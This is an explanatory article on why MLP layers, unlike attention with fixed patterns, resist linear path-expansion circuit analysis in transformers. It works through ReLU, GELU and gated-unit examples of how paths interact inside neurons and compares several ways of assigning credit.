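# Why MLP layers resist linear circuit analysis in transformers

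## Transformers as sums of paths, and what an MLP layer does

Circuit analysis, one of the main methods of mechanistic interpretability, explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the weights that produce it. Transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, alternate between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which transform the information at each word separately. Once a researcher fixes where each attention layer takes its information from, a transformer with only attention layers is a linear function of its input, and its weights multiply out into a sum of paths from input to output. MLP layers prevent this decomposition because each of their units adds its inputs together and then applies a nonlinear function to the total.

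### From tokens to predictions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands. An embedding matrix, W_E, maps each token to a vector. At the end of the model, an unembedding matrix, W_U, maps the final vector at each position to one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

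The layers in between all work on the same running vector. Each one computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back in, so that nothing disappears unless a later layer subtracts it. This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer it equals

x_final = x_0 + (outputs of all attention layers) + (outputs of all MLP layers),

where x_0 is the token's embedding. Multiplication by W_U distributes over the sum, so the logits are a sum as well, with one contribution from each component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the prediction of a full transformer in this way, MLP layers included. A researcher can therefore always measure how far a given layer directly raised or lowered a given prediction. What the sum leaves open is how the layer arrived at its output, and for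 that one has to go inside it.

### An attention head with its pattern fixed

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. To produce its output at position i, a head multiplies the stream vector at every position j up to i by a matrix W_V, takes a weighted average of the results with weights A_ij, and multiplies that average by a second matrix W_O:

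head output at i = W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j.

The table of weights A is the head's attention pattern. If the entries of A are fixed numbers, the formula only multiplies by constants and adds. The map is therefore linear, meaning that doubling every x_j doubles the output, and the output for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes fixing the attention patterns as a thought experiment in which the model is run twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second forces the heads to use those patterns, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

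The attention pattern is a nonlinear function of the input, because the head scores each pair of positions by multiplying two linear readings of the stream and then applies a softmax to the scores. The equations here also omit layer normalization, which rescales the stream each time a layer reads from it, because for any one input all of it except a single scaling factor can be folded into the neighbouring matrices.

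### Path expansion

Take a model with one attention layer and no MLP. Write t_j for the token at position j, as a list of zeros with a single one at that token's place in the vocabulary, so that its embedding is W_E t_j. The stream after the layer is the current token's embedding plus the output of each head h. Multiplying by W_U gives

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t_j.

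This is a path expansion, which rewrites the network as a sum of terms, one for each route from input to output. The term W_U W_E is the direct path, where the embedding goes directly through the residual stream to the unembedding. It involves no other position, so it can only represent which token tends to follow the current one ("Obama" after "Barack"). Every other term belongs to one head. The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary, and each number is how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another.

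Such a table can explain behavior that would be hard to explain from the model's inputs and outputs alone. Suppose a head raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Whether the head attends to "keep" depends on both "keep" and the current word, "in" or "at", but what it then adds to the logits depends only on "keep". The head must therefore also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the expanded weights of their one-layer models. They also found that most heads use much of their capacity for copying. A test on the eigenvalues of the bracketed matrix indicated that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly raise the logits of the tokens they attend to.

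The explanation is complete only in the sense that no step in the algorithm remains mysterious. Nobody can hold all of it in mind, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table for a single head has some 2.5 billion entries. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares this to understanding a giant linear regression.

Adding layers creates longer paths. In a two-layer model, a path can pass through a head in the first layer and then a head in the second. Elhage and colleagues call the product of the two heads' matrices a virtual attention head. With 12 heads per layer, the expansion has 169 terms: one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair. The number of terms grows exponentially with depth, but each is still a product of known matrices and can be studied separately.

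Researchers test which terms matter by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero, an average or its value on another input, and measuring what changes. A path is harder to remove than a single component, so Elhage and colleagues ran their two-layer model repeatedly with its attention patterns fixed. They fed each head's saved output from one run into the next to limit how many heads a path could cross. The differences in prediction error between runs showed that the virtual heads contributed little in this model, though Elhage and colleagues thought virtual heads might well matter more in larger ones.

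Elhage and colleagues' contribution in 2021 was to use this algebra to interpret trained models. They credit Dong and colleagues, who had already derived the same path structure while studying what attention networks can express.

### What a circuit explains

The word "circuit" comes from earlier work on image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of a network made up of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in a layer's activation space. Examples are a curve at a certain angle in an image and a mention of a certain person in a text. The researchers' standard example of a circuit involves a group of units in the classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. The weights into these units from simpler line and curve detectors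 lie along the shape of the curve, so the weights show how the units detect it. As a check, the researchers set the weights by hand to match this explanation and got units that behaved much like the originals.

Unlike a record of when units are active, an explanation in terms of weights shows why a behaviour occurs and predicts what the network will do on untested inputs. The best-known example from attention-only transformers is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, the head raises the probability of "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Elhage and colleagues traced this to two heads in successive layers. The first copies into each position information about the token just before it. The second matches the current token against that information to find the position right after the earlier occurrence, then copies the token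 there. If this account is correct, the mechanism should not depend on the text making sense. Elhage and colleagues tested the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, and the heads still attended to the right places.

The definition of a circuit has become looser for transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, allows the nodes of a circuit to be either features or whole components, such as an attention head or an entire MLP layer. A diagram with an MLP layer as a node can therefore be a correct circuit without explaining what happens inside that layer.

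### The MLP layer

An MLP layer acts on each position separately and computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b) + b_out,

where x is the stream vector at that position, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, b and b_out are constant vectors (biases), and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate by itself. In the original transformer of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The models that Elhage and colleagues had in mind use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

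The hidden coordinates between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. Neuron k has a vector of input weights w_k, which is a row of W_in, and a vector of output weights v_k, which is a column of W_out. The number w_k·x + b_k that it receives before σ acts is its pre-activation, and the number after σ is its activation. The whole layer is then a sum over neurons,

MLP(x) = b_out + Σ_k σ(w_k·x + b_k) v_k,

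in which each neuron tests the stream for one pattern and adds one fixed vector to it, in an amount that depends on the result of the test. The hidden layer is usually four times as wide as the residual stream; in the original transformer the widths were 2,048 and 512. Many current models depart from this basic form. Llama 3, for instance, uses a gated variant in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream together.

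Because σ acts on each coordinate separately, the neurons form a privileged basis, which the residual stream lacks. If two matrices are applied with nothing between them, one can rotate the intermediate vector and undo the rotation in the second matrix without changing the output, so no set of axes is more meaningful than any other. Applying σ between the matrices rules this out. Ferrando and colleagues give this as the reason to expect that individual neurons might be meaningful.

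### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. This makes circuits harder to analyze because the possible meanings multiply across connections. Olah and colleagues point out that a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 possible connections between meanings, which cannot be considered individually.

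The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In one experiment, they trained networks to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. A purely linear network kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. When the output had a ReLU and the features were rarely active, the network stored more than 5 features in overlapping directions, because the ReLU could filter out much of the interference between them. In this setting, superposition depended on the same kind of nonlinear function that obstructs path expansion.

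It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in those models as a hypothesis, and they cite a result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### The omission of MLP layers in 2021

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues worked out path expansion for models with at most two layers, all of them attention layers. GPT-3, their example of a large model of the time, has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs throughout. They described the omission of MLP layers as "a major weakness" of their work, and in a February 2023 comment Chris Olah, who had led the project, called the lack of progress on MLP layers its biggest weakness. Some circuits in full-sized models run mainly through attention heads, and the framework applies to those, but MLP layers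 hold most of a standard transformer's parameters.

They could not carry the linear expansion through the MLP layers because GELU is nonlinear. The alternative was to work neuron by neuron, as Olah's group had done with image classifiers, but this required neurons whose meaning they could identify, and they found few. The main exception was a group about 5% of the way through the model, whose neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Clearer neurons would have made the neuron-by-neuron approach workable, but the layer would still have been nonlinear.

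## Why path expansion stops at an MLP layer

The nonlinear function in an MLP layer interrupts path expansion at a single point, between a neuron's pre-activation and its activation. Everything before that point still multiplies out. Take the one-layer attention model again and add an MLP layer after its heads. With the attention patterns fixed, the pre-activations at position i are

pre-activations at i = W_in W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_in W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t_j + b.

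Elhage and colleagues give this formula, without the bias, in the notes at the end of their 2021 paper. It is the earlier logit formula with W_in in place of W_U, and researchers can read it the same way. Row k of W_in W_E shows how much each vocabulary token raises or lowers neuron k's pre-activation when it is the current token. Row k of the matrix in brackets shows the same for tokens that head h attends to.

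The stretch after the layer is linear too. The activations reach the logits through the matrix W_U W_out, whose column k lists what one unit of activation in neuron k adds to each token's logit. In a deeper model, this matrix gives the full effect on the logits only for the last MLP layer, since the output of an earlier one also reaches the logits through the MLP layers above it. Between two neighbouring MLP layers, path expansion connects the activations of the lower layer to the pre-activations of the upper one. A transformer with fixed attention patterns is therefore a series of linear stretches, each of which expands into paths that begin or end at neurons. But no path, in the sense of a product of known matrices, runs from a token through a neuron to a logit.

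### One neuron with two inputs

Path expansion relies on the rule f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), which holds for every linear function but not for ReLU or GELU. Suppose a neuron with zero bias receives 2 from the direct path and −1.5 from an attention head. Its pre-activation is 0.5, and so is its ReLU activation. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 2 and 0, which add up to 2. GELU is smooth, but the gap is about the same. The activation is roughly 0.35, while the separate values, 1.95 and −0.10, add up to 1.85.

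An exact sum needs another term for the interaction between the two paths. For the ReLU neuron, this term is 0.5 − 2 − 0 = −1.5. Because it depends on both paths, assigning it to either one is a convention. One such convention adds the paths one at a time and attributes to each the change it causes. If the direct path comes first, it raises the activation from 0 to 2, and the head then lowers it by 1.5. If the head comes first, it changes nothing because ReLU turns its negative contribution into zero, and the direct path then raises the activation to 0.5.

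| Way of assigning credit | Direct path | Head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each path on its own | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Direct path added first | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Head added first | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two orders | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| Each path removed from the full sum | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

An ablation experiment measures the values in the last row. Removing the direct path lowers the activation by 0.5, and removing the head raises it by 1.5. If these changes measured what each path contributes, the contributions would be +0.5 and −1.5, and the activation would be their sum, −1, but this neuron's activation cannot go below zero.

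Averaging over all orders gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. DeepLIFT, a method for attributing a network's output to its inputs, includes a version of this rule called RevealCancel. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes how RevealCancel sorts a neuron's inputs into those that push it up and those that push it down, computes each group's Shapley value, and divides that value proportionally within the group. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives a formula for a related method, Deep SHAP, that splits each interaction equally among the inputs involved. In the example, each path takes half of the −1.5, which again leaves 1.25 and −0.75. These averages sum to the right total, but nothing in the neuron's weights corresponds to 1.25.

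A neuron's output can also come entirely from interactions. Suppose a neuron detects the phrase "Golden Gate". The current token "Gate" contributes 1, an attention head contributes 1 when the previous token is "Golden", and the bias is −1.5. Either contribution alone leaves the pre-activation at −0.5, so the ReLU outputs zero. Together they produce an output of 0.5, which is due entirely to their interaction. Someone analyzing one path at a time would conclude that this neuron never fires.

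### How many terms an exact expansion needs

With n contributions a_1, …, a_n, an exact expansion has one term for every non-empty subset S of them:

σ(b + a_1 + … + a_n) = σ(b) + Σ_S I(S).

For a set S of paths into a neuron, I(S) is the joint effect of the paths in S, minus the terms for all smaller subsets of S. With n paths, there are 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets, and only n of them contain a single path. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 13 paths reach each neuron, so the expansion of one neuron can have 8,191 terms, of which 8,178 are interactions. If we also separate each head's contribution by the token it came from, a context of 100 tokens gives 1,201 paths, and the number of subsets has 362 digits.

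Many of these terms may be zero. With ReLU and no bias, paths whose contributions have the same sign do not interact. For example, 2 and 1 give 3 whether they are added before or after ReLU. How many interactions matter in a trained model has to be measured. Still, ReLU and GELU set no limit on how many paths can interact at once, whereas a function that squared its input would produce interactions only between pairs.

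A second MLP layer makes the problem worse. Suppose that only two paths, a and b, enter the first MLP layer. A neuron in the second layer receives a and b directly through the residual stream. From the first layer, it receives a part due to a, a part due to b and a part due to their interaction. Expanding the neuron's output over these five inputs gives 31 terms, one for each non-empty subset. Grouping the terms by which original paths they involve leaves three groups, but each group mixes several routes through the two layers, which the expansion was meant to separate.

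### Expansions with a remainder

The idea of a deep network as a collection of paths predates the transformer. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) rewrote networks with residual connections as collections of paths of different lengths. Damaging the networks showed that the paths did not depend strongly on one another. In a 110-layer network, most of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

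It is tempting to conclude that the output of such a network is the sum of its paths. For one transformer block with attention A and MLP layer M, that would make the output

x + A(x) + M(x) + M(A(x)),

with one term for each way through the block. But the block computes x + A(x) + M(x + A(x)), and the two expressions agree only if M(x + A(x)) equals M(x) + M(A(x)), which is the rule that failed for the single neuron. The four-term sum does hold for a linearized block, in which A and M are the matrices that describe the response to very small changes around one input. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) states it in that form.

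Two weaker descriptions are true of every transformer, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) illustrates both. In the "factorized" description, each component reads the residual stream as the sum of all earlier components' outputs. The "treeified" description shows every path from input to output separately. Researchers can use it to design experiments that alter one path and leave the rest unchanged, but an MLP layer where several paths meet still acts on their sum.

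Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, recover a sum of paths by adding a remainder to it. A jet is a Taylor polynomial, the usual approximation of a smooth function near a point, treated as a function of that point. To split f(x_1 + x_2), the method expands f around x_1 and around x_2 separately and takes a weighted average, with weights that add up to one. At order zero, which uses no derivatives, this gives

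f(x_1 + x_2) = w_1 f(x_1) + w_2 f(x_2) + remainder.

Repeating the step through all L blocks of a network produces 2^L paths, as many as a linear residual network has, plus a remainder.

For the GELU neuron above, equal weights assign 0.98 and −0.05 to the two paths, leaving a remainder of about −0.58, which is larger in magnitude than the activation. Weights of roughly 0.22 and 0.78 would make the remainder zero, but only for this pair of inputs. Including first derivatives, again with equal weights, leaves a remainder of 0.36. Including them also means evaluating each polynomial at the full sum, so each term depends on both paths.

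Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder need not vanish at higher orders and that the expansions are not unique. They say the expansions should be seen as ways of rewriting a computation rather than approximating it. On 100 example sentences and several GPT models, the expanded logits pointed in nearly the same direction as the real ones, with cosine similarities close to 1. This is evidence about the sum of the terms, not about each term, because very different sets of terms can have the same sum. Chen and colleagues tested individual terms by ablating MLP layers and heads that the expansion had assigned a role, and the relevant logits fell every time. For four heads in OLMo-7B, though, the falls ranged from 0.157 down to 0.0001. One likely reason, they say, is that the paths they had selected for these heads left out every MLP layer.

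Contextual decomposition is a simpler way to split an activation into parts that add up to it. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) describes the method as dividing a layer's input into a part of interest and everything else, and counting every term that depends on both as "everything else". In the ReLU example, this principle credits the direct path with 2 when that path is the part of interest, and the head with 0 when the head is. The two parts add up to the activation within each run, but the credits for the direct path and the head, which come from separate runs, do not.

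### Whether attention is different in kind

Attention is also nonlinear, and the 2021 framework handled this by fixing the attention patterns. The same method works formally on an MLP layer. A neuron's activation equals its pre-activation times a multiplier that depends on the input. This multiplier is 0 or 1 for ReLU and about 0.69 for the GELU neuron above. With the multiplier fixed, the neuron is linear, and its activation splits exactly into contributions of 2 and −1.5 for ReLU, or 1.38 and −1.04 for GELU.

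*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) proves that an attention head can implement an MLP neuron. The proof uses SiLU, a close relative of GELU that multiplies its input z by the logistic function of z, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. The construction adds one constant token to the sequence, and the head at each position attends only to that position and to the constant token. The head gives its own position a score of 0 and the constant token a score of −w·x, where w holds the neuron's input weights. The softmax then places a weight of logistic(w·x) on the head's own position. If the head's value and output matrices turn x into (w·x)v and the constant token into zero, the head outputs SiLU(w·x)v, which is what the neuron would have written to the stream. A rescaled SiLU stays within about 0.02 of GELU everywhere. The construction needs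 one head per neuron, or 2,048 additional heads for each MLP layer of the original transformer.

*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) claims that GELU introduces curvature that no combination of attention and residual connections can supply, but Huben and Morris's heads are a counterexample, though an artificial one. The argument starts from the fact that attention is linear to first order around any given input, but so is every smooth function, including an MLP layer with GELU.

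For an ordinary attention head, a new input changes the numbers A_ij but not the matrix W_O W_V, so a table computed once from the weights applies to every text. Freezing an MLP layer, however, gives the matrix W_out D W_in, where D is a diagonal matrix with one multiplier for each neuron. These multipliers change from token to token, so the matrix does too, and what one learns from it at one token may not apply to the next.

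Even this difference is smaller than it seems, because a single neuron's input and output weights are the same for every token, just as a head's matrices are. An MLP layer has thousands of these small reusable pieces, while an attention layer has a dozen or so large ones. Whether the reuse helps circuit analysis depends on whether individual neurons have interpretable meanings.

For both kinds of layer, freezing also leaves out why the pattern or multiplier took the value it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in attribution graphs, which trace a model's response to one prompt through the features active inside it. The group at Anthropic had been drawing these graphs with all attention patterns frozen, and the paper says the missing information makes them useless for many prompts. For example, when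 Claude 3.5 Haiku is given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt", it continues with "Sally". The graph linked this answer directly to the earlier "Sally", which showed that the model repeated the name because it attended to it, but not why it attended to it.

To explain attention, Kamath and colleagues expanded the scores that a head computes before its softmax. Each score multiplies two linear readings of the residual stream, so it is exactly a sum over pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position attended to. In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attended partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match against, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. The expansion stops at the softmax, which makes the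 attention each position receives depend on the scores of the others, so it does not directly explain why a head did not attend to other positions.

The corresponding question is easier for a single neuron than for an attention head, because the neuron's pre-activation is a sum over paths rather than pairs of paths. But there are far more neurons than heads. To get features at every layer, Kamath and colleagues gave up linear attributions through MLP layers, and they warn that the results may be uninterpretable or hold only for the prompt being studied.

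### Nonlinear neurons and unreadable neurons

Nonlinearity and the shortage of readable neurons are separate obstacles. Nonlinearity prevents expansion into a sum of end-to-end paths, but a nonlinear neuron can still be explained. One could fully explain the imaginary "Golden Gate" neuron by stating which tokens raise its pre-activation, how high the pre-activation must go before the neuron fires, and which predictions the neuron then promotes. This requires finding neurons clear enough to describe in these terms.

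In a February 2023 comment, Olah cited work by Black and colleagues as significant evidence that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic, with a few exceptions such as the "an" neuron that Miller and Neo identified. Even if the layer were linear, researchers would still need units with clear meanings.

In July 2025 Olah revisited the framework in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), notes that the company asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. By then researchers could extract features from superposition, and he used these features to restate what attention heads do. A copying head turns a feature for X into a feature that makes the model output X. A previous-token head turns X into "the previous token was X". The 2021 paper could detect copying from positive eigenvalues because, in a table with features for X along one side and features for outputting X along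 the other, a copying head has its large entries on the diagonal.

These notes on the framework cover only attention heads and do not extend path expansion to MLP layers. By then, Anthropic had turned to transcoders for MLP layers. Transcoders are wide networks with few active units, which Anthropic trained to replace the MLP layers.

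## ReLU, GELU and gated linear units compared

How strongly two paths interact inside a neuron depends on the MLP layer's nonlinear function. ReLU and GELU gave almost the same result for the neuron that received 2 and −1.5, but they differ in ways that matter to circuit analysis. Most current open-weight models use gated linear units instead of plain ReLU or GELU. Each gated neuron multiplies two linear projections of the residual stream, so paths interact even where the nonlinear function is almost a straight line.

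### ReLU, GELU and SiLU

All three functions multiply the pre-activation z by a number between 0 and 1 that itself depends on z.

| Function | Formula | Multiplier | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 below zero, 1 above | 0 below zero, 1 above |
| GELU | zΦ(z) | Φ(z) | Φ(z) + zφ(z) |
| SiLU | z s(z) | s(z) | s(z) + z s(z)(1 − s(z)) |

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function.

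ReLU passes positive inputs through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If a neuron's pre-activation is 5, the effects of changes to its inputs add up exactly as long as the total stays above zero. Paths interact only when adding or removing some of them moves the total across zero.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU from a random version of this switch, which keeps the input with probability Φ(z) and otherwise replaces it with zero. The average result is zΦ(z). Far from zero, GELU is hard to tell apart from ReLU: it gives 2.996 at z = 3 and −0.004 at z = −3. In between it curves, and close to zero

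GELU(z) ≈ z/2 + z²/√(2π),

with the next term in z⁴. The squared term makes inputs interact. If the neuron receives x + y, expanding the square leaves a cross-term of about 0.80xy that belongs to neither input. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) uses this cross-term to build a multiplier from three GELU neurons, which receive x + y, x and y. Subtracting the second and third activations from the first and rescaling gives roughly xy. For x = y = 0.1 the result is 0.0099 instead of 0.01, but for x = y = 0.5 it is only 0.19 instead of 0.25.

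GELU also has a shallow dip below zero. *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) puts its lowest value at about −0.17, near z = −0.75. The slope is negative to the left of that point, so a path that raises the pre-activation from −2 to −0.75 lowers the activation from −0.05 to −0.17. For positive z, the slope rises above 1, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives its maximum as 1.129, at z = √2.

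The multiplier and the derivative are the same number for ReLU but differ for GELU. At z = 0.5, GELU's multiplier is 0.69 and its derivative is 0.87. The multiplier reproduces the neuron's output, while the derivative predicts how the output responds to a small change in z, so a researcher has to choose which one to use in a linear description of a GELU neuron.

*Searching for Activation Functions* (Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, 2017) used automated search to find the more general function z s(βz) and named it Swish, a name also used for SiLU. Setting β to 0 gives the straight line z/2, and increasing it brings the function closer to ReLU. SiLU has β = 1, and Hendrycks and Gimpel approximate GELU with β = 1.702. SiLU therefore straightens out more slowly than GELU. At z = 3 it is still 5% below z, and its dip below zero is deeper than GELU's, reaching −0.28 near z = −1.28. In an image classifier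 trained with SiLU, Ramachandran and colleagues found that a large share of pre-activations lay between −5 and 0, where this dip is.

### How a gated layer works

A gated linear unit (GLU) gives each neuron two sets of input weights instead of one. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions of the design in a transformer's MLP layers. Without biases, the layer computes

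MLP(x) = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron thus takes a gate reading g = w_gate·x and a second linear reading u = w_up·x. Its activation is σ(g)u, and it adds its output weights, a column of W_down, to the stream in that amount. The function σ is SiLU in a SwiGLU layer and GELU in a GEGLU layer. An ungated GELU neuron can subtract its output weights only slightly, in the dip below zero. A gated neuron can add or subtract them in any amount, depending on the sign of u.

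The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer reduced the neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. He trained each model to fill in missing stretches of text and measured its log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on held-out text. ReLU scored 1.677, GELU 1.679 and SiLU 1.683, so replacing ReLU with either of the others made almost no difference. Gating lowered the score to 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU. A gated layer without the nonlinear function σ reached 1.648, so multiplication alone gave about two thirds of the improvement. Each figure comes from a single training run, but in shorter runs that Shazeer repeated, the standard deviation was at most 0.010.

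Shazeer offered no explanation for the results and credited them to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the theoretical reasons for them as poorly understood.

When the gate reading is large, σ(g) is close to g, and the activation is close to the product gu. Both readings are sums over the same paths through the network, so the activation is a sum over pairs:

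gu = Σ_p Σ_q g_p u_q,

where g_p is what path p contributes to the gate reading and u_q is what path q contributes to the other. An attention score has the same form before the softmax. With the 13 paths of a one-layer, 12-head model, the sum has 169 terms, of which 13 involve a single path and 156 involve two different ones. An ungated GELU neuron with an equally large pre-activation would simply add its inputs.

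The neuron is also nonlinear when the gate value g is small. Near zero, σ(g) is about g/2, so the activation is about gu/2, which is still a product. As long as the gate is open, doubling x multiplies the activation by roughly four. The neuron becomes simple only when g is strongly negative, because its output is then almost zero.

### A gated neuron with two inputs

Suppose a neuron with a GELU gate receives input from a direct path and an attention head. The direct path contributes 3 to the gate input g and 1 to the linear input u, and the head contributes 2 to each. The totals are g = 5 and u = 3, so the activation, GELU(g) × u, is about 15. The direct path alone would produce an activation of 3.0, and the head alone would produce 3.9. The remaining 8.1 comes from their interaction. In an ungated GELU neuron that received 3 and 2, the interaction would be 0.05.

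If we treat σ(g) as equal to g, the activation expands to 3·1 + 2·2 + 3·2 + 2·1. The first two products each come from a single path. The last two, which add up to 8, each depend on both paths, and different methods divide this 8 between the paths differently.

| Way of assigning credit | Direct path | Head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each path on its own | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Gate reading fixed at 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
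| Other reading fixed at 3 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Derivative times contribution | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Interaction split equally | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Fixing the gate corresponds to fixing an attention pattern. The neuron becomes linear in u, so its activation can be split exactly into contributions from each path, but a path gets no credit for opening the gate. Fixing u instead also gives the right total, but it reverses which path appears more important.

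The derivative gives twice the right total because the product rule counts each of the two readings once in full. Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the derivative along a straight line from zero to the actual input, and gives almost exactly 7 and 8. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) uses this method to split the activations of ungated GELU neurons. There, it multiplies each path's contribution by Φ(z), just as holding the multiplier fixed does, so the choice between the two methods matters only for gated neurons.

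### Two input directions

A product of two readings can also be written as a difference of two squares:

gu = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²].

Expanding the squares confirms this, because g² and u² cancel and leave 4gu inside the brackets. Since g and u are linear functions of x, their sum and difference are too. The sum has weights w_up + w_gate, and the difference has weights w_up − w_gate, up to a sign that disappears in the square.

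For the neuron above, the formula gives ¼(64 − 4) = 15. If u were −3, it would give ¼(4 − 64) = −15. A strongly positive activation requires a large reading along w_up + w_gate, and a strongly negative one requires a reading of large magnitude along w_up − w_gate. A bare product would also be positive when g and u were both negative, but in a gated neuron the gate is then closed, so each sign of the output has its own effective input direction.

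Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, derive these directions from the derivative. When the gate is well open, the activation rises fastest along u w_gate + g w_up, which is 3w_gate + 5w_up for our neuron. If the two weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between this direction and w_up + w_gate is 0.97. If u were 1 instead of 3, the similarity would fall to 0.83, and w_up alone would be a better match, at 0.98. So the effective directions are good descriptions only when g and u are of similar size.

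Shabalin and Piotrowski checked the prediction on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model. When these neurons were strongly active, their average directions roughly matched the prediction. Strong activations mostly occurred when the gate reading was positive, and the activations themselves were negative about as often as positive. When comparing neurons with transcoder features, Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

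The sum g + u also depends on the relative lengths of the weight vectors, so doubling g and halving u changes it, even though the product (g·x)(u·x) stays the same. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a product neuron by a symmetric matrix. Its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are the sum and difference of the two weight vectors after both are scaled to the same length, so this rescaling doesn't affect them.

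### Gated units in open-weight models

Among the models Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, the Gemma 2, 3 and 4 models use GEGLU layers, while the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 models use SwiGLU layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) cites the Qwen 3 developers' report, which specifies SwiGLU for the dense models, those that use all their weights on every token. OLMo, Mistral and Yi models also use SwiGLU. Plain GELU and ReLU appear in older models that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, such as GPT-2 (GELU) and OPT (ReLU).

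Some newer models are mixtures of experts, which divide each MLP layer into many small gated blocks and use only a few for each token. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a layer has 256 such blocks of 512 neurons each, and every token goes through eight of them plus one block that all tokens share. The choice of blocks depends on the input, so a path expansion has to fix that choice as well as the gates.

### Input and output weights of gated neurons

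In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined the neurons of 12 gated models without running any text through them. For each neuron, they computed the cosine similarities between w_gate, w_up and the output weights. In most neurons, w_gate and w_up were nearly perpendicular, so these neurons read two different directions in the residual stream.

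In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons had output weights with an absolute similarity above 0.5 to one of their input vectors. In layers 7 to 11, the share reached half. More than 80% of these neurons were what Gerstner and Schütze call conditional enrichment neurons, whose output weights resemble w_up but not w_gate. When its gate is open, such a neuron strengthens something already in the residual stream. In the last few layers, the typical neuron's output weights point slightly away from w_up, so it weakens what it detects. In similar studies of GPT-2 and OPT, neurons that remove what they detect appeared mostly in early layers, and Gerstner and Schütze question whether findings from those models apply to gated ones.

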